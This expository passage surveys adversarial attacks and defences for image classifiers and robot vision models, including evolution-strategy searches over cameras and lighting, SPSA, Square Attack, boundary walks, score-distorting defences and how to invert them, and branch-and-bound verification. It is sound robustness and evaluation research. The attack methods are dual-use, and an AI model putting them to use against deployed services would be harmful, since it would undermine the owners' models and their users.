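Moving a camera around an object, or a lamp around a room, takes more than three numbers. Ten are too many for a fine grid, and ten random samples may all miss. An evolution strategy uses the results of earlier samples to decide where to sample next. The most common one here is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It repeats three steps:

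1. **Sample.** Draw a set of candidate settings from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2C)$. The mean $m$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix $C$ determines the directions in which the candidates spread.
2. **Rank.** Run the model on every candidate and order them by how much they hurt it.
3. **Update.** Move the mean to a weighted average of the best $k$ candidates, $m\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i x_i$, where the best has the largest weight. Then stretch $C$ along the directions in which the good candidates lie.

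Suppose the search moves a camera sideways and upwards, starting from (0, 0), where the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.80. Three candidates, (1.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5), give probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. The best two are those with the lowest probabilities, and weighting them by 2/3 and 1/3 gives a new mean of (1.33, 0.67). Both of these candidates lie up and to the right of the start, so the next candidates spread further in that direction. *BadWorld* (2026), which applies CMA-ES to whole camera paths, notes that the covariance matrix can capture coordinated movements, such as a pan combined with a zoom.

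Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used this loop in CMA-Search, an attack described in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models in 11 categories, drawing the camera and lighting settings at random from known ranges. Ten numbers describe the camera: its position, the point it looks at, which way is up, and its field of view. Eleven more describe each lamp. CMA-Search starts from an image that the classifier gets right, ranks candidates by the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. It stays within the ranges used for training, so any image it finds could have appeared in the training set.

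| Classifier | Accuracy on random images | Attack succeeds by moving the camera | Attack succeeds by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet18, the camera settings changed by an average of 1.8% of their range and the lighting by 6.5%. These classifiers were not very accurate to begin with, so small changes could easily cause errors, and each rate comes from repeated samples of only 20 images. But the changes are small, and gradient descent through a differentiable renderer did poorly at finding such errors. The researchers blamed this on the low number of dimensions, as Engstrom and colleagues had.

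Other groups have since used similar searches against vision-language models. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) uses CMA-ES to search over lighting, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search over the shape and colour of projected light.

### Training on what the search finds

Madan and colleagues tested retraining only on toy data, which consisted of two separate boxes of points in 100 dimensions. They added 20,000 adversarial examples to 100,000 training points, but CMA-Search still succeeded every time. They had expected this because the examples came from the same distribution as the training points, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger. The examples also came from a single round of search against the network before retraining.

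Repeating the search during training works much better. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, searched over six camera parameters with a related evolution strategy. For each object they kept a mixture of 15 normal distributions over bad viewpoints, so that training would cover several peaks of the loss. To save time, they updated the mixture for only one object per category in each epoch. Late in training the viewpoints became less varied and the classifier overfitted to them, so the researchers also let objects of the same category share viewpoints. Sharing works because views that make one sofa hard to recognise tend to do the same for other sofas.

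| Training | ResNet-50, adversarial views | Vision transformer, adversarial views |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Random views added | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial views added | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. The gains were much smaller on real photographs from unusual angles than on rendered views. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in odd positions, ResNet-50 improved only from 35.9% to 37.4%.

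*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) uses no starting image. A program generates each scene and its correct label from 13 to 69 numbers, and the attacker looks for the scene that causes the most error. During training, 16 CMA-ES searches run in parallel and supply 224 of the 256 images in each batch. The rest are random scenes. The weight update uses every image the searches try, so searching needs almost no extra model runs. Every 40 steps, the method restarts the quarter of the searches that have found the least error or are too close to others.

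They then attacked each finished model with six search methods, at a million queries each, and with the worst scenes found for all the other models:

| Task (number of parameters) | Worst error, random scenes in training | Worst error, best alternative | Worst error, CMA-ES in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface directions (25) | 43.4° | 37.4° | 27° |
| Finding a chair, simple rooms (13) | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
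| Finding a chair, full rooms (69) | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| Human pose (49) | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |

The alternatives, which draw random scenes and give more weight to those with high loss, helped much less because a bad scene that is never sampled can't receive any weight. Random sampling was a poor test for the same reason. In the full rooms, the worst error among a million random scenes was 0.028 for the model trained on random scenes, while CMA-ES found an error of 1.91 with as many queries. Across 100 models, neither random sampling nor a method that divides the space into boxes found the worst case. CMA-ES found it for 45 models and three other adaptive searches found it for the remaining 55, which supports testing with more than one adaptive search.

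Training with CMA-ES failed in 2 of 15 runs on surface directions, which ended with worst errors above 40 degrees on scenes that other runs handled far better. Parameters that change a scene erratically can make a model look robust, much as gradient masking does for gradient attacks. In an early version of the simple rooms, any small movement of an object changed its colour unpredictably. A search on each model trained with CMA-ES found an average worst error of 1.13, but scenes found on other models produced 3.11.

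*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to search for object orientations that cause failures in robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One such model, π0.5, failed 4% of its simulated tasks normally, 35% with random orientations and 86% with orientations chosen by the search. Training on the cases found reduced the 86% to 57%, while normal failures rose only to 5%. Some of the remaining failures may not be errors of perception, since a cup lying on its side can also be harder to grasp.

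Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, searched over the colour, brightness, height and beam angle of a spotlight using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each trial using a statistical model of the earlier ones. The most damaging spotlight cut a robot model's success rate from between 58% and 89% to zero on all three sets of simulated tasks. Training with random changes of colour and brightness restored success under attack to about its normal level, but it also taught the model to ignore colour. When a real robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, success under normal light was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% without this training.

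The random changes had included every possible hue shift, and a shift that turns a red ball blue also changes which ball is correct. Such an image is no longer an adversarial example, and training on it teaches the model something false. When the researchers randomly varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

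## Searching over pixels by querying the model

The searches over cameras, lights and scenes mostly varied a few dozen numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a typical ImageNet input has about 150,000. A grid search can't cover that many, and CMA-ES would need a covariance matrix with over nine million entries even for the smaller image. An attacker who sees only the model's scores therefore either estimates the gradient from queries or tries random changes and keeps those that lower the margin.

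### Estimating the gradient

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, a method from 1992. The attacker wants to lower the margin $f$. At each step the program draws $n$ random directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the nudge. The attacker then moves the image in the direction $-\hat g$ and projects it back into the allowed set.

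The two-pixel image from the first section shows how this works. It was $x=(0.50,\,0.20)$, with the margin $4x_1-6x_2$. Let $\delta=0.01$ and take two directions:

- Along $(1,1)$ the two margins are 0.78 and 0.82. The slope is −0.04/0.02 = −2, so this direction contributes (−2, −2).
- Along $(1,-1)$ the margins are 0.90 and 0.70. The slope is 10, and the contribution is (10, −10).

The average is (4, −6), which is exactly the gradient of the margin, so the attacker has found the gradient with four queries and no backward pass.

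Real images need far more directions. Each contribution mixes the effect of one pixel value with the effects of all the others, added with random signs, and only averaging removes this noise. Uesato and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy, allowing changes of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. SPSA lowered accuracy to 29% with 256 directions per step, 2% with 2,048, and zero with 8,192. ZOO, a method that estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time, left 43% accuracy at 2,048 estimates per step. SPSA changes all the pixels at once, so every pair of queries gives some information about each of them.

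For their main tests, the researchers used 8,192 directions per step and up to 100 steps. Each direction takes two queries, so an attack that fails after all 100 steps uses over 1.6 million queries on a single image, although many attacks succeeded within ten steps.

SPSA can also succeed where the exact gradient misleads, because it measures the effect of a finite step. Suppose that the margin along some direction is

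$$m(t)=1-2t+0.05\sin(200t)$$

The margin falls steadily as $t$ grows, except for a steep ripple that never moves it by more than 0.05. At $t=0$ the exact slope is −2 + 10 = +8, so a gradient attack moves in the wrong direction. A finite difference with $\delta=0.05$ spans several ripples and gives about −2.5, which has the right sign. Finite differences also help when a model rounds its input, because the exact slope is zero between rounding thresholds but a large enough $\delta$ crosses one.

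But the nudge has to be large enough. With $\delta=0.001$, the estimate in this example is +7.9, nearly as wrong as the gradient itself. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues therefore warn in *Square Attack* (2019) that gradient masking can stall finite-difference attacks too, and their own attack doesn't use slopes.

### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search whose proposals suit image classifiers. For the L-infinity ball it works as follows:

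1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, at random.
2. **Propose a square.** Pick a random position and, for each colour channel, set the change inside the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
3. **Keep or discard.** Run the model once. If the margin has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise restore the previous image.
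4. **Repeat with smaller squares.** Shrink the squares on a fixed schedule, and stop when the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out.

If the stripes lower the margin from 3.0 to 2.2 and the first square raises it to 2.4, the attacker discards that square. If the next square lowers the margin to 1.9, the attacker keeps it and adds later squares to the changed image. Squares commonly start at 5% of the image, which is about seven pixels by seven on CIFAR-10. When the area halves, the side shrinks to about five pixels.

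Every proposal moves pixels by the full amount allowed, and PGD's sign steps also tend to end up at that limit. Changing a whole block at once works well on convolutional networks, which compute their features from neighbouring pixels. Each proposal takes one query, while SPSA may need thousands before it first moves the image.

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, measured how many queries Square Attack needs against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. It found an adversarial example for every correctly classified test image, with a median of 67 queries. The mean was 147 because a few images took far more. On ImageNet, at a larger $\varepsilon$, the median was 31 for a convolutional network and 102 for a vision transformer. Krone and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the attack's initial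 stripes, which its designers had tuned for convolutional networks.

Their own attack, RIBA, makes more use of each query. It stores every change it has tried and the resulting score, and trains a tiny network to predict scores from changes. It then uses that network's gradients to adjust a distribution of new changes, so most of the optimisation doesn't require querying the target. The median number of queries on the same CIFAR-10 network fell to 50.

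### Genetic attacks

A genetic attack keeps a whole population of candidate changes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, describe the usual loop:

1. Draw a population of random changes within the allowed set, and score each by how close it comes to fooling the model.
2. Select parents by tournament: pick a few candidates at random and take the best of them.
3. Combine two parents into a child that takes each pixel's change from one parent or the other, with equal probability.
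4. Mutate some children by adding random noise.
5. Carry the best candidates over unchanged, and repeat with the new generation.

A population can explore several parts of the allowed set at once. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, count this diversity among the main reasons to use such methods, since different attacks can expose different weaknesses. Mixing parents is the weak point. Suppose one parent changes four neighbouring pixels by (+8, +8, −8, −8) and the other by (−8, −8, +8, +8). A child may inherit (+8, −8, −8, +8), which matches neither parent and may not fool the model.

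Kim and colleagues replace this step with one that uses gradients, so their attack needs the model's weights. They draw a curve between the two parents, bend it with gradient steps until the loss is high at three points along it, and take the best points as children. In 25 tests each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they connected two PGD attacks on the same image with such a curve under an L-infinity limit. Every point they checked on the curves still fooled the network. Separate adversarial examples for a single image therefore often lie in one connected region, and randomly mixing their pixels can easily produce an image outside it.

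### Walking along the boundary

Square Attack and the genetic loop need the model's scores, but the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. In the two-pixel example, the original is (0.50, 0.20) and the attack starts at (0.20, 0.80), which the model misclassifies.

| Move | Point reached | Model's answer | Decision | Distance from the original |
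|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the original | (0.35, 0.50) | Wrong | Keep | 0.34 |
| Halfway again | (0.425, 0.35) | Wrong | Keep | 0.17 |
| Halfway again | (0.4625, 0.275) | Right | Go back | 0.17 |
| Sideways, at the same distance | (0.40, 0.335) | Wrong | Keep | 0.17 |
| 30% of the way to the original | (0.43, 0.2945) | Wrong | Keep | 0.12 |

The last point differs from the original by less than 0.10 in each pixel, so it is an adversarial example in the allowed set from the first section. The sideways move was necessary because walking straight toward the original soon reaches the boundary, and another part of the boundary may be closer to the original. Each trial gives the attacker only a yes or a no, so the search takes many queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), label-only attacks need thousands of queries where good score-based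 attacks need dozens.

### What query attacks uncovered

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues re-examined several defences whose designers had tested them mainly with transfer attacks. Their results show which defences a better gradient attack could break and which required a gradient-free attack.

| Defence | Data and $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
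|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradient steps averaged over the randomness |
| Denoising network before the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through both networks |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% | SPSA |

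JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. PixelDefend first changes the image into one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, and this takes so many steps that gradients vanish when propagated back through them. SPSA uses only the model's output scores, so neither problem affects it. But attacking PixelDefend with SPSA took so much computation that the researchers could test only 100 images.

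Attacking the denoising network and the random resizing did not require a gradient-free search. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, but its designers had not attacked it together with the classifier. It had still won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defence they would face.

In the last row, by contrast, SPSA did worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network despite its far larger budget, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Krone and colleagues obtained a similar result eight years later with one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. PGD with 10,000 steps and RIBA with 10,000 queries each fooled the network on 18 of 100 correctly classified images. So when a network's gradients are sound, a query attack usually does no better than a good gradient attack.

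Query attacks are a useful test for gradient masking because they don't use gradients. If a query attack finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, even though the query attack has less information, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and Hein included Square Attack in their AutoAttack suite for this purpose. The other three attacks all follow gradients, so masking could make all three fail.

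For sparse changes, where the attacker repaints only a few pixels, search can be stronger than gradient attacks even without gradient masking. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapts random search to this task. The attack holds a set of pixels and colours, swaps a few of them at a time, and keeps a swap if it helps. It outperformed all the gradient attacks in the paper's comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although those attacks had access to the model's weights.

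Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, point out that known black-box attacks don't guarantee success. They instead train a copy of the target model near the image being attacked, attack the copy with gradients, and try the result on the target. If the result doesn't fool the target, they add it to the copy's training data and search a smaller region. They prove that, under assumptions about the copy, this succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee cannot hold if the target has no adversarial example to find.

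### Defences that distort the scores

Misleading gradients don't affect Square Attack, but it still relies on the model's scores. A company that sells access to a model can alter the scores it returns without changing the predicted label. All the adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker can no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence from 2022, returned a margin that rose over certain stretches while the true margin fell. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated it with a simple change to Square Attack. When the search gets stuck, the attacker starts keeping proposals that raise the returned margin, then switches back when it gets stuck again. With one version of the defence, an ImageNet network's accuracy was 73.4% under ordinary Square Attack and 22.2% under the modified attack. Dashtbani and colleagues used the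 same change against another version on CIFAR-10, which raised the share of images they attacked successfully from 46% to 81% and the average number of queries from 115 to 2,946.

Fu and colleagues then designed a defence to mislead an attacker in both directions. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length 6. For a true margin $L$ in the interval from 0 to 6, the returned margin is one of

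$$1.8+0.7L\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.8-0.3L$$

The choice alternates between narrow bands of $L$, each 0.12 wide. Under the first formula, a better candidate gets a lower returned margin, as it should. Under the second it gets a higher one. The following candidates show what happens to an attacker who starts at a true margin of 4.9:

| Candidate | True margin | Returned margin | Attacker's decision |
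|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.9 | 5.23 | |
| A | 4.5 | 0.45 | Keep, rightly |
| B | 3.1 | 0.87 | Discard, wrongly |
| C | 2.0 | 3.20 | Discard, wrongly |
| D | 4.7 | 0.39 | Keep, wrongly |

Once the attacker has accepted A, nearly every real improvement looks worse unless it is large enough to reach the next interval or change the label. Reversing direction does not help for long, because the first formula then misleads the attacker instead.

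Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, with 2,500 queries per image and changes of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave Square Attack four rules for accepting a proposal:

| Rule for keeping a proposal | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the margin falls | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% |
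| Sometimes keep a worse proposal, with fixed probability | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| The same, with a probability that declines over time | 58.1% | 60.9% |

The rule that produced the 60.9%, which they treat as the defence's worst-case result, is a poor attack. It leaves even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so it can't show that the defence works.

The formulas allow a better adaptive attack. With these constants, the first formula always gives at least 1.8 and the second always gives at most 1.8. An attacker who knows the constants can use this to tell which formula produced a given value, which Fu and colleagues argue is impossible, and then undo the distortion. For example, a returned margin of 0.45 must come from the second formula, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.45)/0.3 = 4.5. The same calculation works in the other intervals, and also when the defence picks between the formulas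 at random. Square Attack could then run on the true margins, just as it does on the undefended network.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose Random Logit Scaling, a defence that multiplies all of a model's scores by a new random number at every query. With multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 43%. The researchers also tested an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, averaging over ten queries raised the success rate from 40% to 55%.

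This defence also leaves usable information in the scores. If the top three scores are 5.0, 3.5 and 1.0, the margin between first and second is 1.5 and the gap between first and third is 4.0, so the ratio of the two is 0.375. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes the gaps to 15 and 40 but leaves the ratio the same. An attacker who lowers this ratio instead of the margin can ignore the multiplier without averaging, as long as the service returns scores for at least three classes. One of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack uses a loss of this kind.

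*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't use randomness. For every input, the program computes the gradient of the scores with respect to the pixels. It then searches for altered probabilities, within a fixed total distortion, whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99% to 31% and added about 15% to the running time.

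The adaptive tests are hard to interpret. On a vision transformer, ordinary Square Attack under an L-infinity limit succeeded on 34% of images. The two attacks meant to exploit the defence did worse, with averaging over ten queries succeeding on 24% and reversing direction on 30%. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence returns the same answer every time and repeating a query ten times only uses up the query budget.

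All three defences preserve the predicted label, so they do not affect a boundary walk. They also leave the weights unchanged, and developers testing their own model can switch the distortion off. Such defences may make an attack harder for an outsider, but they do not change how robust the model is.

### Training: search for the place, gradients for the colours

Uesato and colleagues considered gradient-free search orders of magnitude too inefficient for adversarial training on images. Krone and colleagues' figures show that the search needs more queries when the model is more robust. RIBA needed 107 queries per image on average against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Against the robust one, it averaged 1,117 queries for each image it broke and used all 10,000 on each of the others, or about 8,400 per image overall. Attacking the 50,000 training images once at that rate would take 420 million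 queries, more than the 330 million forward passes that the earlier estimate gave for all 200 epochs of ten-step PGD training.

The practical alternative is to use search only for the part of the attack that gradients handle badly. An adversarial patch is a small square that the attacker can fill with any colours and place anywhere in the image. An 8-by-8 patch has 192 colour values, which PGD can optimise well because each can change gradually. The patch's position can change only by whole pixels, so it has no useful gradient. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 625 possible positions, and checking a neighbouring one takes a single forward pass.

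*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) describes an attack that alternates between gradient steps on a patch's colours and trial moves of the patch, accepting a move if it raises the loss. One version tries a single random direction at a time, and a more thorough version, which needs more computation, tries all four. Training on these patches made classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs much more robust to patch attacks. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

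Sparse changes make it much harder to search for the right pixels to change. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, and neighbouring choices need not have similar effects. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models against l0 Bounded Adversarial Perturbations*, made training practical by using gradients to choose the pixels as well as their colours. Their attack keeps one set of numbers for the colours and another that ranks the pixels, updates both with gradient steps, and changes only the highest-ranked pixels. The resulting networks resisted a range of sparse attacks better than earlier networks did.

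A network trained this way needs a final test with a search attack. The training can leave the network's gradients pointing to the wrong pixels, as the negative correlations in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest. If a gradient attack then fails, the network will look robust even if it isn't. Zhong and colleagues therefore combine their gradient attack with a black-box search when they evaluate.

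## Branch and bound over a network's activation patterns

A query attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, because they may lie in parts of the allowed set that it never reached. An attacker who has the weights can sometimes find out whether any exist by dividing the allowed set into regions, proving that some contain no adversarial example, and searching the rest. If the proofs cover every region, the network is right on the whole allowed set, so the same procedure can serve as an attack and as a verifier.

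This form of branch and bound relies on a property of the most common network unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. When its input $z$ is positive, the unit is on and passes the input through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The list of which units are on and which are off is called the activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, the network is a linear function of the pixels, so finding the lowest margin is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of patterns. A small classifier for MNIST digits with about 4,800 units has $2^{4800}$ conceivable patterns, a number with more than 1,400 digits, although most can't occur for any allowed input.

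### A network with three units

Suppose a network has one input $x$, which the attacker may set anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin

$$f(x)=0.6-0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-2.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-0.5)$$

The model is wrong where $f$ is below 0. Three units have eight combinations of on and off, but only three occur over more than a single point:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Margin | Lowest margin |
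|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | On | Off | Off | $0.6-0.4x$ | 0.2 at $x=1$ |
| −0.5 to 0 | Off | On | Off | $0.6-0.4x$ | 0.6 at $x=0$ |
| −1 to −0.5 | Off | On | On | $1.8+2x$ | −0.2 at $x=-1$ |

Starting from $x=0$, gradient descent on the margin moves right, because the margin falls in that direction, and ends at $x=1$ with a margin of 0.2. The adversarial examples lie to the left of $x=-0.9$, beyond a peak of 0.8 at $x=-0.5$. With small steps, the attack finds them only if it starts to the left of the peak. A random start does so one time in four, so ten random starts would almost certainly be enough.

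The odds can be much worse in high dimensions. If ten pixels each had to start in the right quarter of their range, only about one random start in a million would succeed, and 500 restarts would have about a 0.05% chance of including one. Loss surfaces needn't be like this, and those in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment apparently weren't.

### The mixed-integer program

To search over patterns systematically, the attacker writes the state of each unit as a variable $s$ that is 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose the unit's input $z$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, and call its output $a$. These conditions then describe the unit exactly:

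$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,s,\qquad a\le z-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}$$

If $s=0$, the third condition forces $a=0$, and the second then requires $z\le 0$. If $s=1$, the second and fourth together give $a=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge 0$. For the third unit in the example, $z=-x-0.5$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the conditions that involve $s$ are $a\le 0.5s$ and $a\le -x-0.5+1.5(1-s)$.

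The attack on the whole network is then

$$\min f\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in S(x),\quad z^{(i)}=W^{(i)}a^{(i-1)}+b^{(i)}\ \text{for every layer } i$$

together with the conditions above for every unit. Here $a^{(0)}$ is the altered image $x'$, and $W^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are the weights and constants of layer $i$. With more than two classes, the attacker solves the program once for each wrong class. It is a mixed-integer program because the pixels can take any value in their range and the states only 0 or 1. (Attacks on tree ensembles use similar programs.)

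General-purpose solvers accept such programs, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. The formulation also requires the network to be piecewise linear. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show how to convert max-pooling layers into ReLUs, but they exclude smooth units such as sigmoids.

### Bounds and pruning

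Bunel and colleagues solve the program by branch and bound, and show that several earlier verifiers had been doing a version of this. For an attack, the procedure is:

1. Pick a region, starting with the whole allowed set.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in that region. If the bound is above zero, discard the region, since no input in it can fool the model.
3. Otherwise try some inputs from the region, and stop if one of them has a negative margin.
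4. If none does, choose a unit that could still be on or off, split the region into the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off, and go back to step 1.

The regions form a tree, with the whole allowed set at the root and single activation patterns at the leaves. Discarding a region prunes everything below it.

The simplest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which computes each unit's range separately and combines the worst cases. In the example, the first two units output at most 1 and the third at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 1.2 = −1.0. No input reaches −1.0, because the first and third units are never on together, but the search still has to split because the bound is negative.

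Splitting on the third unit completes the search. If the unit is off, $x$ is at least −0.5, the last term vanishes, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the search discards three quarters of the interval without testing any input there. If the unit is on, $x$ is at most −0.5, which also fixes the states of the other two units. The margin is then $1.8+2x$, which reaches its minimum of −0.2 at $x=-1$, so that input is an adversarial example.

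The choice of unit affects how many splits the search needs. Splitting on the first unit, which divides the interval at 0, would have left a region from −1 to 0 with a bound of −0.6, and the search would have needed a second split. Verifiers can also halve the range of an input instead of splitting on a unit. Bunel and colleagues found this highly effective on small problems with few inputs. But an image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one usually does little to tighten the bound, so for larger networks they split on units. Their rule estimates how much each possible split would raise the lower bound and picks the one with the largest estimated increase.

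Better bounds mean fewer splits. A common way to get them is to let each $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear one. The conditions on $s$ then amount to

$$a\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Bunel and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and output $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, because it allows both ReLUs to equal 4 at once. The linear relaxation gives −4, which is the true minimum and proves the claim without splitting.

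A good bound doesn't by itself locate an adversarial example. In the three-unit network, the relaxation raises the bound at the root from −1.0 to −0.2, which is the true minimum. But the relaxed program reaches −0.2 at every $x$ from −1 to 0, including $x=0$, where the real margin is 0.6. An attacker still has to search further down the tree to find which of these inputs is actually adversarial.

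### BaB-Attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to find adversarial examples rather than rule them out. A verifier has to cover every region, so it usually splits the one with the worst bound first, and its tree grows wide but stays shallow. An attacker needs only one leaf with a negative margin, so its search should reach the leaves quickly. The paper's attack, BaB-Attack, uses three techniques to do this.

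Beam search works down from the root, splitting on eight units at a time, which turns one region into 256. A verifier called α,β-CROWN then computes a lower bound for each region. It bounds each unit's output by straight lines and passes these through the network on a graphics processor, which is faster than solving a linear program per region and lets it handle thousands of regions in parallel. The attack drops the regions with positive bounds and draws some of the others at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-0.1\cdot\text{bound}}$. A region with a bound of −11 is 2.7 times as likely to be kept as one with a bound of −1. The attack splits the regions it keeps again, and a general-purpose solver takes over the most promising ones well before all their units are settled.

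The other two techniques use near-misses, which are allowed inputs that the model still gets right by a small margin. PGD finds the first ones with little computation, and BaB-Attack adds better ones as it runs. Diving fixes the units that have the same state in all the near-misses, which leaves the solver much less to search. Neighbourhood search instead starts from the bottom of the tree, with the activation pattern of one good near-miss. It frees the units whose states differ among the near-misses, and the solver finds new states for them along with new pixel values. Running PGD again from the near-miss had not helped, since PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised it. The solver can cross a ridge that stops PGD because it compares whole linear pieces.

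Both techniques assume that adversarial examples resemble near-misses, but this assumption can be wrong. In the three-unit network, most gradient runs end at $x=1$. If the pool held only that input, diving would fix the third unit off and exclude every adversarial example. Neighbourhood search would also fail if it freed only the third unit, because the first unit would stay on and keep $x$ above 0.

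### What BaB-Attack found

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on hard inputs, meaning images that earlier attacks had not broken and a verifier had not proved safe. To find them, they ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then AutoAttack, on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove the remaining images safe. They ran each attack below afresh on the hard inputs. They ran the generic solver on the full mixed-integer program and limited both it and BaB-Attack to one hour per image.

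| Network and $\varepsilon$ | Already broken by PGD and AutoAttack | Hard inputs | Square Attack | Generic solver | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B, 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C, 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D, 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E, 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F, 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 0 | 9 | 26 |

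On MNIST B, successful runs averaged 167 seconds for BaB-Attack and 2,210 seconds for the generic solver. Square Attack took 12 seconds per image, even with far more queries than its default, but found adversarial examples for only three images.

BaB-Attack finds adversarial examples that strong gradient attacks miss, but only a few. On MNIST B, PGD and AutoAttack, which take less compute, had already found 2,271 adversarial examples and shown that robust accuracy was at most 73.62%. BaB-Attack lowered this bound to 73.30%. α,β-CROWN had proved that robust accuracy was at least 67.46%, so the robustness of the remaining 584 images is unknown. Over the six networks, BaB-Attack broke 88 of 3,200 hard inputs, while the attacks that take less compute had already broken 13,430 inputs.

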